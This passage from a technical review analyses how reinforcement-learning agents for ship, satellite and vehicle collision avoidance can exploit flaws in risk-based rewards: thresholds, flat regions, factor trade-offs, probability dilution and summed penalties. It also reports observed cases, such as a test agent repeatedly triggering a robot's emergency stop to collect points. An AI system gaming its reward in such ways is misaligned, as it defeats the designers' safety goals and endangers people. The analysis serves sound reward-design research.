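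The DCPA score stops changing beyond 1,500 m, so the second factor is zero there. The index multiplies the DCPA and TCPA scores, so the first factor is zero whenever the TCPA score is zero. Passing distance then has no effect through this term, even if the ships are forecast to pass very close to each other. In Waltz and Okhrin's index, the first factor is zero for the smaller of the two risk terms. The first factor is also zero everywhere for any quantity the designer left out, such as a target ship's rate of turn.

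A real manoeuvre usually changes several parts at once, so the designer has to add up one product for each part, and these products can cancel each other out. In the same example, a rise of 0.064 in the bearing score would offset the benefit of passing 100 m wider.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that some information is lost before any scoring, because a score usually measures the motion a vehicle carries out, which can differ from the motion the agent requested. A heavy tanker barely responds to a quick flick of the rudder, so an index based on position and velocity would hardly change if an agent constantly swung the rudder back and forth.

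Leaving a behaviour out of the reward allows an agent to behave badly but does not cause it to. For example, one of the driving agents that Zhu and colleagues examined improved on a behaviour that its reward did not measure.

### Whether an agent finds the gap

This mathematics does not predict what a particular agent will learn. Skalse and colleagues state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that a simplified score leads to hacking only if the optimiser can exploit what the score misses. The optimiser can do this without understanding the weakness, by repeatedly favouring high scores.

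In recent theory, the effect of a reward error depends heavily on the agent's starting behaviour. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimization. They prove that a wrong reward for behaviour that is very unlikely at the start hardly affects the result, because training adjusts each behaviour in proportion to how often the agent already shows it.

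In the crossing example, suppose the agent initially passes ahead in 1% of encounters and divides the rest equally between the other two actions. Under the simplest version of their update rule, the initial push towards passing astern is about 33 times as strong as the push towards passing ahead, even though the proxy scores passing ahead higher. The agent would first learn to pass astern, the truly best action, but given enough time it would still drift towards passing ahead. The guarantee also weakens with longer training, because the starting probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with training length.

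Some errors in the measure even help the agent learn. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for a very long time around a mediocre behaviour that is common at the start. Scoring that behaviour too low can push the agent towards something better. By this reasoning, a designer who penalised small, late turns more than they deserve might help an agent discover early, substantial ones.

Two November 2026 studies of language models support the emphasis on starting behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later spread more accurately than initial frequency alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed in a small artificial problem that a habit can spread merely because it accompanies high scores, even if the reward does not measure it; a habit must still appear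 during training to spread.

Ship agents differ from these models because they usually start from nearly random steering and make hundreds of decisions per episode. If an exploit required one particular choice out of five rudder settings at each of 20 steps, random steering would produce it about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, so a reward given only at the end of the episode would almost never reinforce it. A continuous risk index is attractive because it gives feedback earlier, but it can also reward each small step towards the exploit, and the agent may then find it quickly.

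## How agents exploit thresholds and flat regions

Designers put cut-offs into danger measures for good reasons. A ship ten kilometres away on a diverging course should not affect the steering, and a watch officer needs a threshold for when a target ship becomes a concern. But when the measure is used as a reward, the agent gets no additional reward for being safer than the cut-off.

Suppose a reward function subtracts a fixed penalty β for any pass closer than 1,500 m and nothing for a wider one, while each metre of clearance lowers the agent's return by k because of the time and fuel it takes. A pass at 1,500 m lowers the return by 1,500k, and a wider pass lowers it further with no benefit. A pass at 1,400 m lowers it by 1,400k plus the full penalty β. The agent therefore does best to pass at exactly 1,500 m if 1,500k is less than β, or to hold its course if 1,500k is greater, and never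 chooses a distance in between.

### The best clearance on a curved threshold

Most published rewards have softer edges. The DCPA score of Larsen and colleagues, for example, falls from 1 at 320 m to 0 at 1,500 m, following ((1,500 − x)/1,180)² at a distance x in between. Suppose an agent can choose its passing distance exactly, once per encounter, and this score is its only measure of danger. Its total cost is

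cost(x) = kx + βu(x)

where u(x) is the DCPA score and β is now the penalty for full risk. Between 320 and 1,500 m, the cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

k − 2β(1,500 − x)/1,180² = 0

x = 1,500 − 696,200 × k/β

If k/β is 0.0005 per metre, the best clearance is about 1,152 m. The agent stops short of 1,500 m because the curve is nearly flat there, so the remaining 348 m or so would lower the score by only 0.087.

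This minimum has to beat the best choice below 320 m. The score is 1 everywhere in that range, so clearance costs k per metre and reduces nothing. The best choice there is zero clearance, at a total cost of β. Substituting the formula for x into the cost gives 1,500k − 348,100k²/β for the minimum on the curve. The two are equal when

348,100(k/β)² − 1,500(k/β) + 1 = 0

The relevant solution is k/β ≈ 0.00082, where the best clearance on the curve is about 926 m. If the penalty for clearance rises slightly, the best choice drops from 926 m to zero, which is a collision course.

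The jump also occurs when the penalty for a detour grows with the square of the sideways distance, instead of by the same amount for every metre. The extra length of a detour grows roughly this way for small turns. With this penalty, the best clearance shrinks to about 572 m and then jumps to zero.

The full index could behave more abruptly than the DCPA curve alone, because it takes the square root of the product of the DCPA and TCPA scores. With the TCPA score fixed, the square root turns the DCPA curve into a straight line. The best clearance is then 1,500 m up to a k/β of about 0.00067 and zero above that, as with the hard cut-off. The other scores complicate this, although the distance score has its own flat region within eight ship lengths.

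All of this is theoretical. The agent that Larsen and colleagues trained rarely collided by the end of training, so its weights evidently did not lead it to cross such a jump.

### What a collision penalty changes

The fixed collision penalty used by Larsen and colleagues makes zero clearance unattractive. Suppose the ships touch if they pass within 80 m of each other, and the collision penalty is at least β. The table shows the best clearance with no collision penalty, with a penalty for passing within 80 m, and with an equally large penalty for passing within 320 m.

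| k/β per metre | No collision penalty | Penalty below 80 m | Penalty below 320 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,430 m | 1,430 m | 1,430 m |
| 0.0005 | 1,152 m | 1,152 m | 1,152 m |
| 0.0008 | 943 m | 943 m | 943 m |
| 0.00085 | 0 m | 908 m | 908 m |
| 0.00095 | 0 m | 80 m | 839 m |
| 0.0018 | 0 m | 80 m | 320 m |

With the ordinary collision penalty, the agent narrowly misses instead of colliding. The penalty also delays the jump a little, to a k/β of about 0.0009, because an agent that gives up must now still keep 80 m of clearance. Making the penalty ten times larger would not change any entry in the table. Starting it at 320 m removes the jump, because the flat region no longer contains an easy option.

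A real agent cannot control its passing distance to the metre, so a large collision penalty would teach it to keep some margin for error. That margin would depend on the errors the agent encountered in training, and could be very small if the simulated target ships never turn.

### A comfort rule that stops at higher risk

The reward in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* penalises unnecessary steering. The agent can move the rudder by 5° at each step, and it loses 0.0488 points for doing so if the risk number of every target ship is at most 0.2. If any ship's risk number is above 0.2, there is no penalty for moving the rudder. Waltz and Okhrin wanted to prevent the very frequent course changes that a human crew would not make, while still letting the agent steer freely in danger.

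The risk itself costs 0.2927 × √CR per step for each target ship, where CR is the risk number. Letting one ship's risk rise from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore costs

0.2927 × (√0.21 − √0.19) ≈ 0.007

points per step, and saves 0.049 points whenever the agent moves the rudder. The higher risk gives a better score, as far as these two terms are concerned, if the agent moves the rudder in more than about one step in seven. If it did so at every step, any risk between 0.2 and about 0.36 would score better than 0.19.

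When a target ship is still far away, 20 minutes from its closest approach, a risk of 0.19 corresponds to a forecast pass about 870 m outside the own ship's domain, and a risk of 0.21 to a pass about 710 m outside it. An agent that still has several rudder movements to make could save points by leaving the forecast at 710 m until it has finished them.

Other reward terms limit the harm. The agent loses 2.93 points per step while a target ship is inside the domain, as much as for 60 rudder movements, so reducing the comfort penalty can't justify letting a ship in. Pointing 30° away from the goal loses it 0.054 points per step, slightly more than one rudder movement. The heading penalty therefore probably influences the agent more than the comfort rule does.

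The rule also has a different kind of flat region, because it counts rudder movements rather than turning. Putting the rudder over to its 20° limit takes four movements, but the rule adds no penalty for holding it there, however long the ship keeps turning.

These calculations were done on paper, but the trained agent's behavior in cases 7 and 8 of the single-ship tests may be relevant. It alternated between large rudder angles to port and starboard. Waltz and Okhrin consider this realistic because each run covers more than an hour, and they don't connect it with the comfort rule.

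Both ships in these tests would reach the same point after 25 minutes, which gives a starting risk of about 0.25. The agent therefore incurs no comfort penalty for moving the rudder until it has brought the risk down to 0.2. This could explain the alternating rudder angles, but the agent may instead have learned to steer imprecisely in those two cases. Comparing the risk at each rudder movement with the cut-off would help to distinguish these explanations, as would retraining the agent with a comfort penalty that applies at every level of risk.

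### Rewards that stop at the edge of a domain

In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained an agent to steer a simulated 340 m ship towards a waypoint among up to six other ships. The ship's domain reaches 2,176 m ahead, 1,088 m to starboard, and 544 m to port and astern. Measured danger falls from 1 at the ship to 0 at the edge of the domain, and is set to 0 outside it.

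The agent earns up to 0.2 points per step for pointing at the waypoint, whatever the danger. It earns up to 0.05 more for turning towards the waypoint, but only when the total danger from all ships is zero. A target ship inside the domain reduces the reward by at least 0.5 points in a step when its danger is rising, and by at least 0.1 when its danger is steady or falling.

In theory, this reward favours passing just outside the domain. The agent earns nothing for keeping a greater distance, and it loses about 0.025 points per step when it points 30° away from the waypoint. The extra reward strengthens this incentive because it becomes available as soon as the last ship leaves the domain. The agent has much less incentive to give up on avoidance, since the penalty for one step of rising danger is more than twice what it can earn by heading for the waypoint.

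In the tests, the agent kept the other ships out of its domain. This supports the conclusion that it learned to avoid them, but such a test can't distinguish an agent that keeps ships just outside the domain's edge from one that stays well clear.

The extra reward contains another cut-off. The agent gains points for reducing the angle to the waypoint but loses none for increasing it. Below 10°, the points depend on the fraction of the error removed, so correcting a 1° error in one step earns the full 0.05, the same as correcting 10°. An agent that swerved by 1° in one step and came back in the next would gain an average of 0.025 points per step and lose almost nothing elsewhere. Yoshioka and Hashimoto do not describe such weaving. A large ship responds too slowly to collect the full amount, and they added training terms that discourage large or abrupt rudder actions.

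Flat regions also appear in terms that are not directly related to distance. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* penalises speeds outside a normal operating range and treats all speeds within it alike. An agent can slow to the bottom of the range without penalty from this term, but the term penalises it for going any slower. The penalty could therefore discourage a necessary stop when the other terms are too weak to outweigh it.

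Abouelazm and colleagues describe a similar design for cars, which penalises a time to collision below a chosen threshold. In one version the penalty is constant, so a time of half a second gets the same penalty as one just under the threshold. In another the penalty is the inverse of the time, which distinguishes those two cases. But with a threshold of four seconds, the penalty still jumps from 0 to 0.25 as the time falls below four, and a car at 4.1 seconds scores as well as one on an empty road. Driving scores that grade comfort as pass or fail also change abruptly at a threshold.

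### Probability limits for satellites

Satellite operators have used a limit on collision risk for years. When tracking data indicate that two objects will pass close to each other, called a conjunction, the operator calculates the probability of collision from their estimated orbits and the uncertainty in them. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that operators of uncrewed satellites commonly manoeuvre when this probability exceeds one in 10,000.

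Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance*, built a planner around such a limit. It starts 72 hours before the closest approach and decides every eight hours whether to fire the satellite's engine or wait for better data. At each decision, it simulates possible futures and picks the action with the best expected score, rather than using a trained policy.

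Each burn lowers the planner's score according to the change in speed it requires. To calculate that change, the program adds small amounts of speed along or against the direction of travel until the probability drops below one in 100,000. The burn therefore leaves the satellite just under the limit by design. A larger burn would use more fuel and score worse.

Stopping there is dangerous because the estimate keeps changing. Among simulated encounters that ended above the limit without a manoeuvre, 6% had been below it at the last update, eight hours before closest approach. A fixed rule that waited for that update dealt successfully with 93.9% of the unsafe encounters. Planners that looked ahead to closest approach managed at least 99.8%, while versions that looked only as far as eight hours before it managed 98.2% and 99.4%. The time at which a score applies its limit can therefore matter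 as well as the limit's value.

These success rates provide little information about the burns themselves. The published procedure ends an encounter as soon as the satellite manoeuvres, so it does not test whether a probability just under the limit stays there after further updates. Kuhl and colleagues suggest a lower limit or a later final decision to reduce the risk that the probability rises late in the encounter. A lower limit would add some margin, but the planner would still reduce the probability only to just below that limit.

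Satellite agents are trained with related rewards. The reward in *OrbitZoo* (2025) discourages thrust when the collision probability is small. Above one in a million, it favours thrust that lowers the probability without moving the satellite far from its intended orbit. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) trains a policy on a weighted sum of fuel use and the risk remaining at the end. The ratio of the two weights plays the same role as k/β in the ship example, because it determines how much fuel a given reduction in risk is worth.

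### How worse data lower the probability

A low collision probability can mean either that the objects will almost certainly miss each other or that their positions are poorly known. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines this flaw, which engineers call *probability dilution*.

Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, D the estimated distance at which they will pass, and S the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, equal in both directions across the line of approach. When S is much larger than R, the probability of collision is approximately

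P ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²)

If S is small, the estimate rules out a collision and the exponential is close to zero. As S grows, a collision becomes compatible with the data and P rises. But a larger S also spreads the probability over a wider area, so less of it falls in the small region where the objects would touch. Beyond a certain point, this makes P fall as the data get worse.

The table applies the formula to two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated passing distance of 200 m. The last column gives the estimated passing distance at which P would drop to one in 100,000, the limit that Kuhl and colleagues use.

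| Position uncertainty S | Probability of collision | Passing distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.000007 | 196 m |
| 141 m | 0.0009 | 470 m |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 1,790 m |
| 3,000 m | 0.000006 | None |

The first and last rows both count as safe. In the first, the operator knows the objects will miss. In the last, the uncertainty is so large that even an estimate showing them on a direct collision course would fall within the limit. With this combined radius, that happens whenever the uncertainty is above about 2.2 km.

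Such uncertainties are realistic. Balch and colleagues report that they are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres when the conjunction is more than a week away. They also examine a NASA group's threshold for high-risk conjunctions, a collision probability above 0.00044. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m on course for a head-on collision, the chance of exceeding this threshold is zero until the uncertainty drops below 170 m. It is 64.8% with an uncertainty of 100 m and 91.2% with 50 m.

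The arithmetic is correct, and Balch and colleagues do not dispute it. They point out that dilution would be reassuring if the orbits varied at random, as they might after firing a badly controlled thruster. In a real conjunction, each object is on one particular path, and poor tracking does not change that path. Balch and colleagues therefore reject the low number as a basis for decisions about manoeuvres, although it can be defended as a fair summary of what the operator knows, since most poorly tracked objects do miss each other. They recommend acting when the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, so that worse data lead to more caution.

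The defence is even weaker when the metric is used as a reward, because an agent may be able to influence the uncertainty or choose when to act on it. In the table's example, a burn needs to produce an estimated passing distance of 1,790 m when the uncertainty is 1 km, but only about 1,340 m when it is 2 km. A planner penalised for larger burns could therefore score better by acting on the worse data.

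Kuhl and colleagues found that, of their fixed rules, burning at the first warning used the least fuel. An early burn has a real advantage because it has more time to change the satellite's position. Dilution could also make early burns look better than they are, and a simulation that ends at the burn would not show how much of the advantage is real.

A ship agent scored on the probability of a domain violation would have the same incentive. It could lower the calculated probability by turning constantly, because manoeuvres make radar tracking less accurate. This result is theoretical, and the exploit would work only if the reward used the measured uncertainty.

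### A report of risk-taking in a trained agent

Luna and colleagues make the most direct claim that a trained agent took risks at a threshold. They used proximal policy optimization to train a satellite agent to avoid debris in a simulator. The agent's reward rises with distance beyond a safe radius and stops rising 8 km past that radius. A similar term rewards the projected miss distance, with a cap of 15 km. Using fuel lowers the reward.

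In 1,000 test episodes, the agent collided 25 times and ran out of fuel five times. Luna and colleagues attribute its failures to "deliberate risk-taking near the boundary". If their explanation were correct, this would be an observed case of an agent giving up safety close to a cut-off.

The published figures do not support this explanation very well. The reward keeps rising for another 8 km beyond the safe radius, so an agent close to the boundary is not in a flat region and has a strong reason to move away. Over an average episode, the distance terms added more than 600 times as many points as the fuel penalties subtracted. The agent usually increased the distance to more than 500 m in about 150 seconds, then coasted with a margin of one to two kilometres. Luna and colleagues say that the reward overemphasises collision avoidance and leads to excessive fuel use, which is the opposite of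 saving fuel by cutting margins.

A simpler explanation is that the agent sometimes had too little time. A satellite that took no action collided after an average of 64 one-second steps. Some of the 25 collisions may have been unavoidable with the available thrust, or the agent may have manoeuvred badly. To show that the agent took risks deliberately, the researchers would have to find that a safer manoeuvre was available in those episodes and that the agent's choice had a higher expected reward.

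Luna and colleagues also trained a second agent on the same reward with a different learning algorithm. It often drifted into very wide orbits, and its average minimum distance from debris was 176 km. This drift looks like a failure to learn rather than an exploit, because the agent collided in 62% of episodes and had a negative average reward. The reward does permit the drift in principle, since it has no term for staying in the assigned orbit and its caps make 20 km and 200 km count the same.

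## How agents exploit weights, angles and sums over time

An agent can also lower a danger measure without exploiting a cut-off. If the measure adds several factors, the agent can improve an easy factor and leave a dangerous one unchanged. If the reward is summed over an episode, the agent can make a danger shorter instead of less severe.

### Trading one factor for another

In the weighted index of Larsen and colleagues, an own ship 29 m long with a target ship 317 m dead ahead on a collision course has closest-approach and bearing scores of 1 and a distance score of 0.5. If the ships are meeting head-on, the approach score is 1 and the index is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. If the own ship is overtaking, the approach score is −1 and the index is 0.45.

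The gap of 0.4 remains however close the ships get. For a ship directly ahead on the same course, the index can never exceed 0.6, even when the own ship's bow is a metre from the other ship's stern. If the own ship is 80 m long, a head-on ship 1,000 m away scores 0.62. An agent between the two could therefore lower its total penalty by giving the distant ship more room and moving closer to the near one.

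This is derived theoretically, and the limited evidence from the trained agent suggests the opposite. Larsen and colleagues show one overtaking manoeuvre from training in which the agent left space, but they chose it to illustrate correct behaviour, so it does not show how often the agent left space.

The weights on whole events can also conflict with safety. In the reward used by Pham and colleagues, a collision subtracts 20 points and leaving the simulated region subtracts 50, before both are scaled by the same factor. If an agent is caught between another ship and the edge of the region, it loses fewer points under these two terms by colliding. This could have contributed to the collisions in their tests, although the policies trained by imitation also collided.

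Zhang and colleagues subtract 300 points for a collision and only 50 for running out of time. Suppose their craft is ten metres from its goal and has one risky way through. Getting there is worth 500 points, 300 for progress and 200 for arrival. If p is the probability of a collision, and any collision happens at the start, trying is better than waiting when

500(1 − p) − 300p > −50

which holds for any p below about 69%. The separate penalty for predicted close passes lowers this limit somewhat, and a safe detour would usually be available. The calculation still shows that a collision penalty can be the largest single number in a reward and leave the agent willing to take a very large risk.

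*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effects of badly balanced reward weights on cars trained on a simulated highway. The cars initially received a high reward for speed, and they learned only to accelerate and soon crashed. After the designers cut the speed reward, the cars survived longer but got stuck changing back and forth between empty lanes. The designers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

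The opposite imbalance produces an agent that avoids danger by not doing its task. In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020), a navigation agent earned points for reaching a target and lost them for collisions. Without an extra reward for exploring, it learned to avoid collisions by spinning in place.

### Turning the bow

In Larsen and colleagues' index, a 90° turn to starboard that moves a target ship from dead ahead to the port beam lowers the index by 0.2, or two penalty points per step, with the distance unchanged. A 60° turn lowers it by 0.16. Head-on ships 1,000 m apart would have to be about 1,430 m apart for distance alone to lower the index by 0.2.

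This incentive is useful in a head-on encounter, where Rule 14 calls for a starboard turn, but less useful in a crossing from starboard. Suppose two ships 1,000 m apart are on a collision course, travelling at equal speeds and at right angles to each other. The own ship is 80 m long, and the target ship is 45° to starboard of its bow, at the edge of the range where the bearing score is 1. The table compares two instant turns of 45°, after which the own ship holds its new course.

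| Own ship's turn | Forecast pass | Index just after the turn | Index summed over the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collision | 0.56 | – |
| 45° to starboard | 383 m, astern of the target ship | 0.53 | 1 (reference) |
| 45° to port | 383 m, ahead of the target ship | 0.42 | About 3 |

Both turns produce the same DCPA, but the port turn lowers the index about five times as much. The port turn moves the target ship out to the starboard beam, where the bearing score is lower, while the starboard turn brings it dead ahead. An agent that looked only at the next step would therefore turn to port and cross ahead of the target ship, which it should avoid under Rule 15.

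Summing over the whole encounter reverses the order. After the port turn the ships are on more similar courses, so they stay close for longer, and the approach score stays high while the own ship is ahead of the other's bow. Larsen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999, so later penalties in a short encounter count almost fully. This helps explain why their agent handled all its crossings from starboard correctly despite the misleading first step.

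The port side of the bearing formula contains a possible error. Both the preprint and the journal version give the score as

((90° − |θ|)/67.5°)², limited to between 0 and 1

where θ is the target ship's bearing. The score falls to zero on the beam, but behind it the bracket becomes negative and squaring makes it positive again. At 135° the score is back to 0.44, and from 157.5° it is 1. On the starboard side it is zero dead astern.

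The designers call 90° the upper limit on the port side, so they probably meant the score to stay at zero beyond it. The figures in the table assume this. If the training program used the formula as printed, an agent with a ship following just to port of its stern could save two points per step by turning 2° to starboard.

### Improving a forecast for a moment

DCPA responds to a turn immediately, even if the ship is about to turn back. When two ships with equal speeds meet head-on at a distance R, a course change of θ raises the forecast from zero to

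DCPA = R × sin(θ/2)

Zhang and colleagues penalise the craft for a target ship only while that ship is forecast to pass within four metres of it and within twelve seconds. At a distance of 20 m, a turn of 23° is enough to switch the penalty off. The craft could then swing across to 23° on the other side of its original course, and would incur the penalty only while passing through the middle. On average it would still head for the target ship, and it would lose little reward for straying from the direct line to its goal.

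This can only postpone the penalty, because the required angle rises to 47° at 10 m and 106° at 5 m, and the reward also penalises fast turns. The exploit is theoretical, but any reward that uses the current DCPA at each step has the same basic weakness of crediting the agent for a manoeuvre before it is complete.

Rapid steering reversals can be a problem in practice. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward patched to subtract two points when a car's steering jumps from one extreme to the other in a single step. The simulator allowed such jumps although no real car can make them, and agents that exploited this would slalom on real hardware. As printed, the penalty applies only to a complete reversal, so a jump from full left to 99% of full right would not be penalized.

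### A test agent rewarded by time to collision

Some researchers look for weaknesses in collision-avoidance software by training agents to cause collisions. These agents' rewards use the same kinds of danger measure with the sign reversed, and they can fail in similar ways.

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, tested Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their agent controlled another car in a simulator. It earned 100 points for a collision and otherwise 1/TTC at each step, where the time to collision is

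TTC = distance / |speed of other car − speed of Apollo|

Cho and Behl explain that TTC falls as the cars drive faster towards each other. That is true only if both speeds are signed along one shared line, and they do not define such a sign. They do allow the other car a negative velocity, but this means driving backwards, so two cars driving forwards both have positive speeds, even if they are facing each other.

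| Situation | Actual closing speed | Difference, speeds without signs | Difference, reverse counts as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Other car reverses at 3 m/s towards Apollo, which follows at 5 m/s | 8 m/s | 2 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Apollo drives away from a parked car at 10 m/s | Moving apart | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

Under either reading, a head-on approach at equal speeds scores no points until the cars collide, while driving away from a parked car does score points. This matters because the other car started on the opposite side of the junction and drove towards Apollo.

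In one experiment, the agent controlled only the other car's speed at fixed points along its route. The car moved out of Apollo's path, waited until Apollo was right behind, and reversed into it. If reversing counted as negative speed, the formula fully rewarded backing towards Apollo and hardly rewarded approaching it head-on. But the collision reward alone could also explain the behaviour, since Apollo normally stopped for obstacles in its path and did not predict that a car would reverse.

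In the other experiment the agent could also control the weather. It set the fog to maximum, so Apollo could not recognise the traffic light and stopped. The cars did not collide, but Cho and Behl count this as a useful discovery because an unexpected stop might cause an accident. Stopping Apollo also raises the reward under their formula if both cars had been moving at similar speeds. Showing that this was an exploit would require comparing the reward in the fog with the reward the agent could earn in clear weather.

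A reward for closeness has the opposite weakness. Two cars side by side at the same speed earn nothing from 1/TTC, but they earn a high proximity reward for as long as they stay together. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses a reward designed to stop an agent from collecting proximity points simply by starting near the tested car and driving parallel to it. This safeguard is indirect evidence that agents can exploit proximity rewards this way.

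### Short close passes and long distant ones

In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, the agent loses points every three seconds in proportion to the square root of each target ship's risk number. Ten minutes at a risk of 0.1 is 200 steps, which gives a penalty of 200 × √0.1, or about 63, before weighting. Two minutes at a risk of 0.8 is 40 steps and gives a penalty of about 36. By the distance term alone, a risk of 0.1 corresponds to a target ship about 2,560 m outside the domain and a risk of 0.8 to one about 250 m outside it, so the agent loses fewer points for the much closer pass.

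The square root causes this order. Waltz and Okhrin chose it to penalise risk earlier and encourage foresight, but it also increases the penalty for small risks relative to large ones.

| Measure of the encounter | Ten minutes at 0.1 | Two minutes at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of √risk | 63 | 36 |
| Sum of risk | 20 | 32 |
| Sum of risk² | 2 | 26 |
| Highest risk | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Adding the penalties for several ships has the same effect, since four ships at a risk of 0.04 each give the same total penalty as one ship at 0.64.

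Summing a penalty over time also favours speed. If the penalty depends only on the ships' positions, passing twice as fast halves the number of steps and therefore the total. The index of Larsen and colleagues has this property, while the speed-dependent margin of Pham and colleagues counteracts it.

Waltz and Okhrin's agent could not change its propeller speed, but it could still shorten an encounter by crossing another ship's course at a steep angle instead of sailing alongside that ship. The separate penalty of 10 per step inside the domain limits how much the agent can gain this way. A head-on ship passing straight through the domain at a relative speed of 14 m/s would be inside for about 30 steps, for a total penalty of about 300.

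These calculations show only that the reward permits the exploit. In the published tests, the agent kept every ship outside its domain, and its starboard loops lengthened encounters, whereas an agent hurrying past other ships to lose fewer points would have shortened them.

### A test agent that kept stopping a robot

The clearest observed exploit of a summed danger measure comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), which studied a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car plant. Its controller predicts where nearby workers will walk and steers around them. As a backup, a laser scanner stops the robot when something enters a zone around it.

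The learning agent controlled a simulated worker and tried to make the robot hit the worker. At each step, the agent chose a turning rate and a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since neither would reveal a fault in the robot.

The risk score was between 100 and 200 for a collision, depending on the speeds. Without a collision, it was zero while the robot stood still and e^(−d) while it moved, where d is the distance in metres. In the first version of the reward, the agent received this score at every step.

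The agent often learned to walk in front of the robot, collect points for being close, and trigger the emergency stop. It then left the scanner zone so that the robot would restart, and repeated the approach until time ran out. Each repetition raised the total reward without exposing a fault. The behaviour sometimes stalled the simulation. Huck and colleagues then ended any attempt in which the worker stayed in the zone too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

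A moving robot one metre away adds 0.37 points per step, so about 270 such steps score as much as the lowest-scoring collision. But training can settle on repeatedly approaching the robot even if a collision would score more, because a worker can get close to the robot far more easily than get past its safety systems.

The second version rewarded the agent only at the last step, with the highest risk score that had occurred. Repeating a medium-risk approach no longer earned anything extra, and Huck and colleagues found no further cases of the exploit.

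The experiments compared both versions with random walking that avoided walls, from three starting positions and with three scanner settings: no scanner, a 1.25 m zone and a 2 m zone. Each combination was repeated three times, with up to 20,000 attempts per run.

| Result | Summed risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with more collisions than random walking | 19 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Observed stop-and-restart exploit | Frequent | None found |
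| Average running time, by configuration | 42 to 78 hours | 20 to 53 hours |

The running times only partly support the explanation. Switching to the maximum saved 19% to 61% of the time with a scanner, but it also saved 19% to 29% without one, when there was no emergency stop to trigger. So something else must account for some of the saving, such as attempts that ended earlier because the agent found more collisions.

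Huck and colleagues also credit the maximum with finding more varied collisions, but the difference is small. They sorted collisions into as many as nine types, and the numbers of types found in each of the nine configurations add up to 62 for the maximum and 61 for the sum. They stress that they tested only one robot system and do not claim the findings hold generally.

### Sum or maximum

A ship that has to avoid danger has the reverse of the factory agent's incentives. A penalty summed over time is large for a long medium risk and can be small for a brief high risk. Penalising only the highest risk gives the expected order in the table above, because a risk of 0.8 then brings a larger penalty than a risk of 0.1, however long each lasts.

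A penalty based on the maximum risk also has a flat region. Once a ship has passed another at a risk of 0.8, it can pass any number of others at up to 0.8 without a further penalty. It could also stay close to a neighbour for an hour and receive the same penalty as for one step. Summing would suit a measure that gave the true chance of a collision per step, since small chances of this kind roughly add up over a voyage. None of the ship indices described earlier gives that chance, so this reason for summing does not apply to them.

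Penalizing the agent for its maximum risk only at the end of an episode also brings back the delayed feedback that made traffic rules harder to learn in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. A designer could instead penalize the agent whenever the risk exceeds its previous peak, by the amount of the excess. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the highest risk, but the agent needs to know the previous peak to predict them.

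Other designers of test agents still sum rewards over time but make a collision worth much more than the steps before it. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the agent earns the collision probability at each step where it is above 0.2, loses one point at each safer step, and earns a much larger reward for an actual collision. That reward has to exceed everything the agent could collect by continuing without colliding. If the probability stayed at 0.9, 100 more steps would earn 90 points.

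Limiting the number of steps is another defence. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an agent that directs two target ships to make an own ship's collision-avoidance system fail. The agent can set at most five new waypoints for each target ship. A collision with the own ship scores zero, and an episode that ends without a failure receives a penalty that grows with the final distance.

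The agent also earns points for steering towards an interception, but these shrink as it uses up its waypoints. Once an interception is impossible, the reward depends on the closest distance so far, so approaching to the same distance again does not increase it. The best of three learning algorithms caused collisions in an average of 66.8 of 100 scenarios over five training runs. All three algorithms used the same reward, so this result does not show how much the reward design contributed.

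### Discounting later danger

How much a discount factor shrinks later penalties depends on the length of each time step. Pham and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 with ten-second steps, so a collision ten minutes ahead counts for 55% of its full penalty and one an hour ahead for 2.7%. Waltz and Okhrin use 0.999 with three-second steps, so the same collisions count for 82% and 30%.

In the reward used by Pham and colleagues, a collision that is certain to happen in an hour adds a penalty of 0.54 points to the current decision, before scaling. A single step very close to another ship can add a penalty of almost one point. If only these penalties counted, the agent would gain more by avoiding that step than by avoiding the later collision.

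But the agent makes a new decision every ten seconds, and the collision penalty is discounted less as the collision approaches. Discounting does lasting harm only if the agent has to act before the penalty has grown large enough. Most avoidance manoeuvres begin well within an hour, so the 55% figure is more relevant to them than the 2.7%. A discounted reward still gives an agent some credit for just postponing a risk, as the weaving craft does.

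### Ending the episode early

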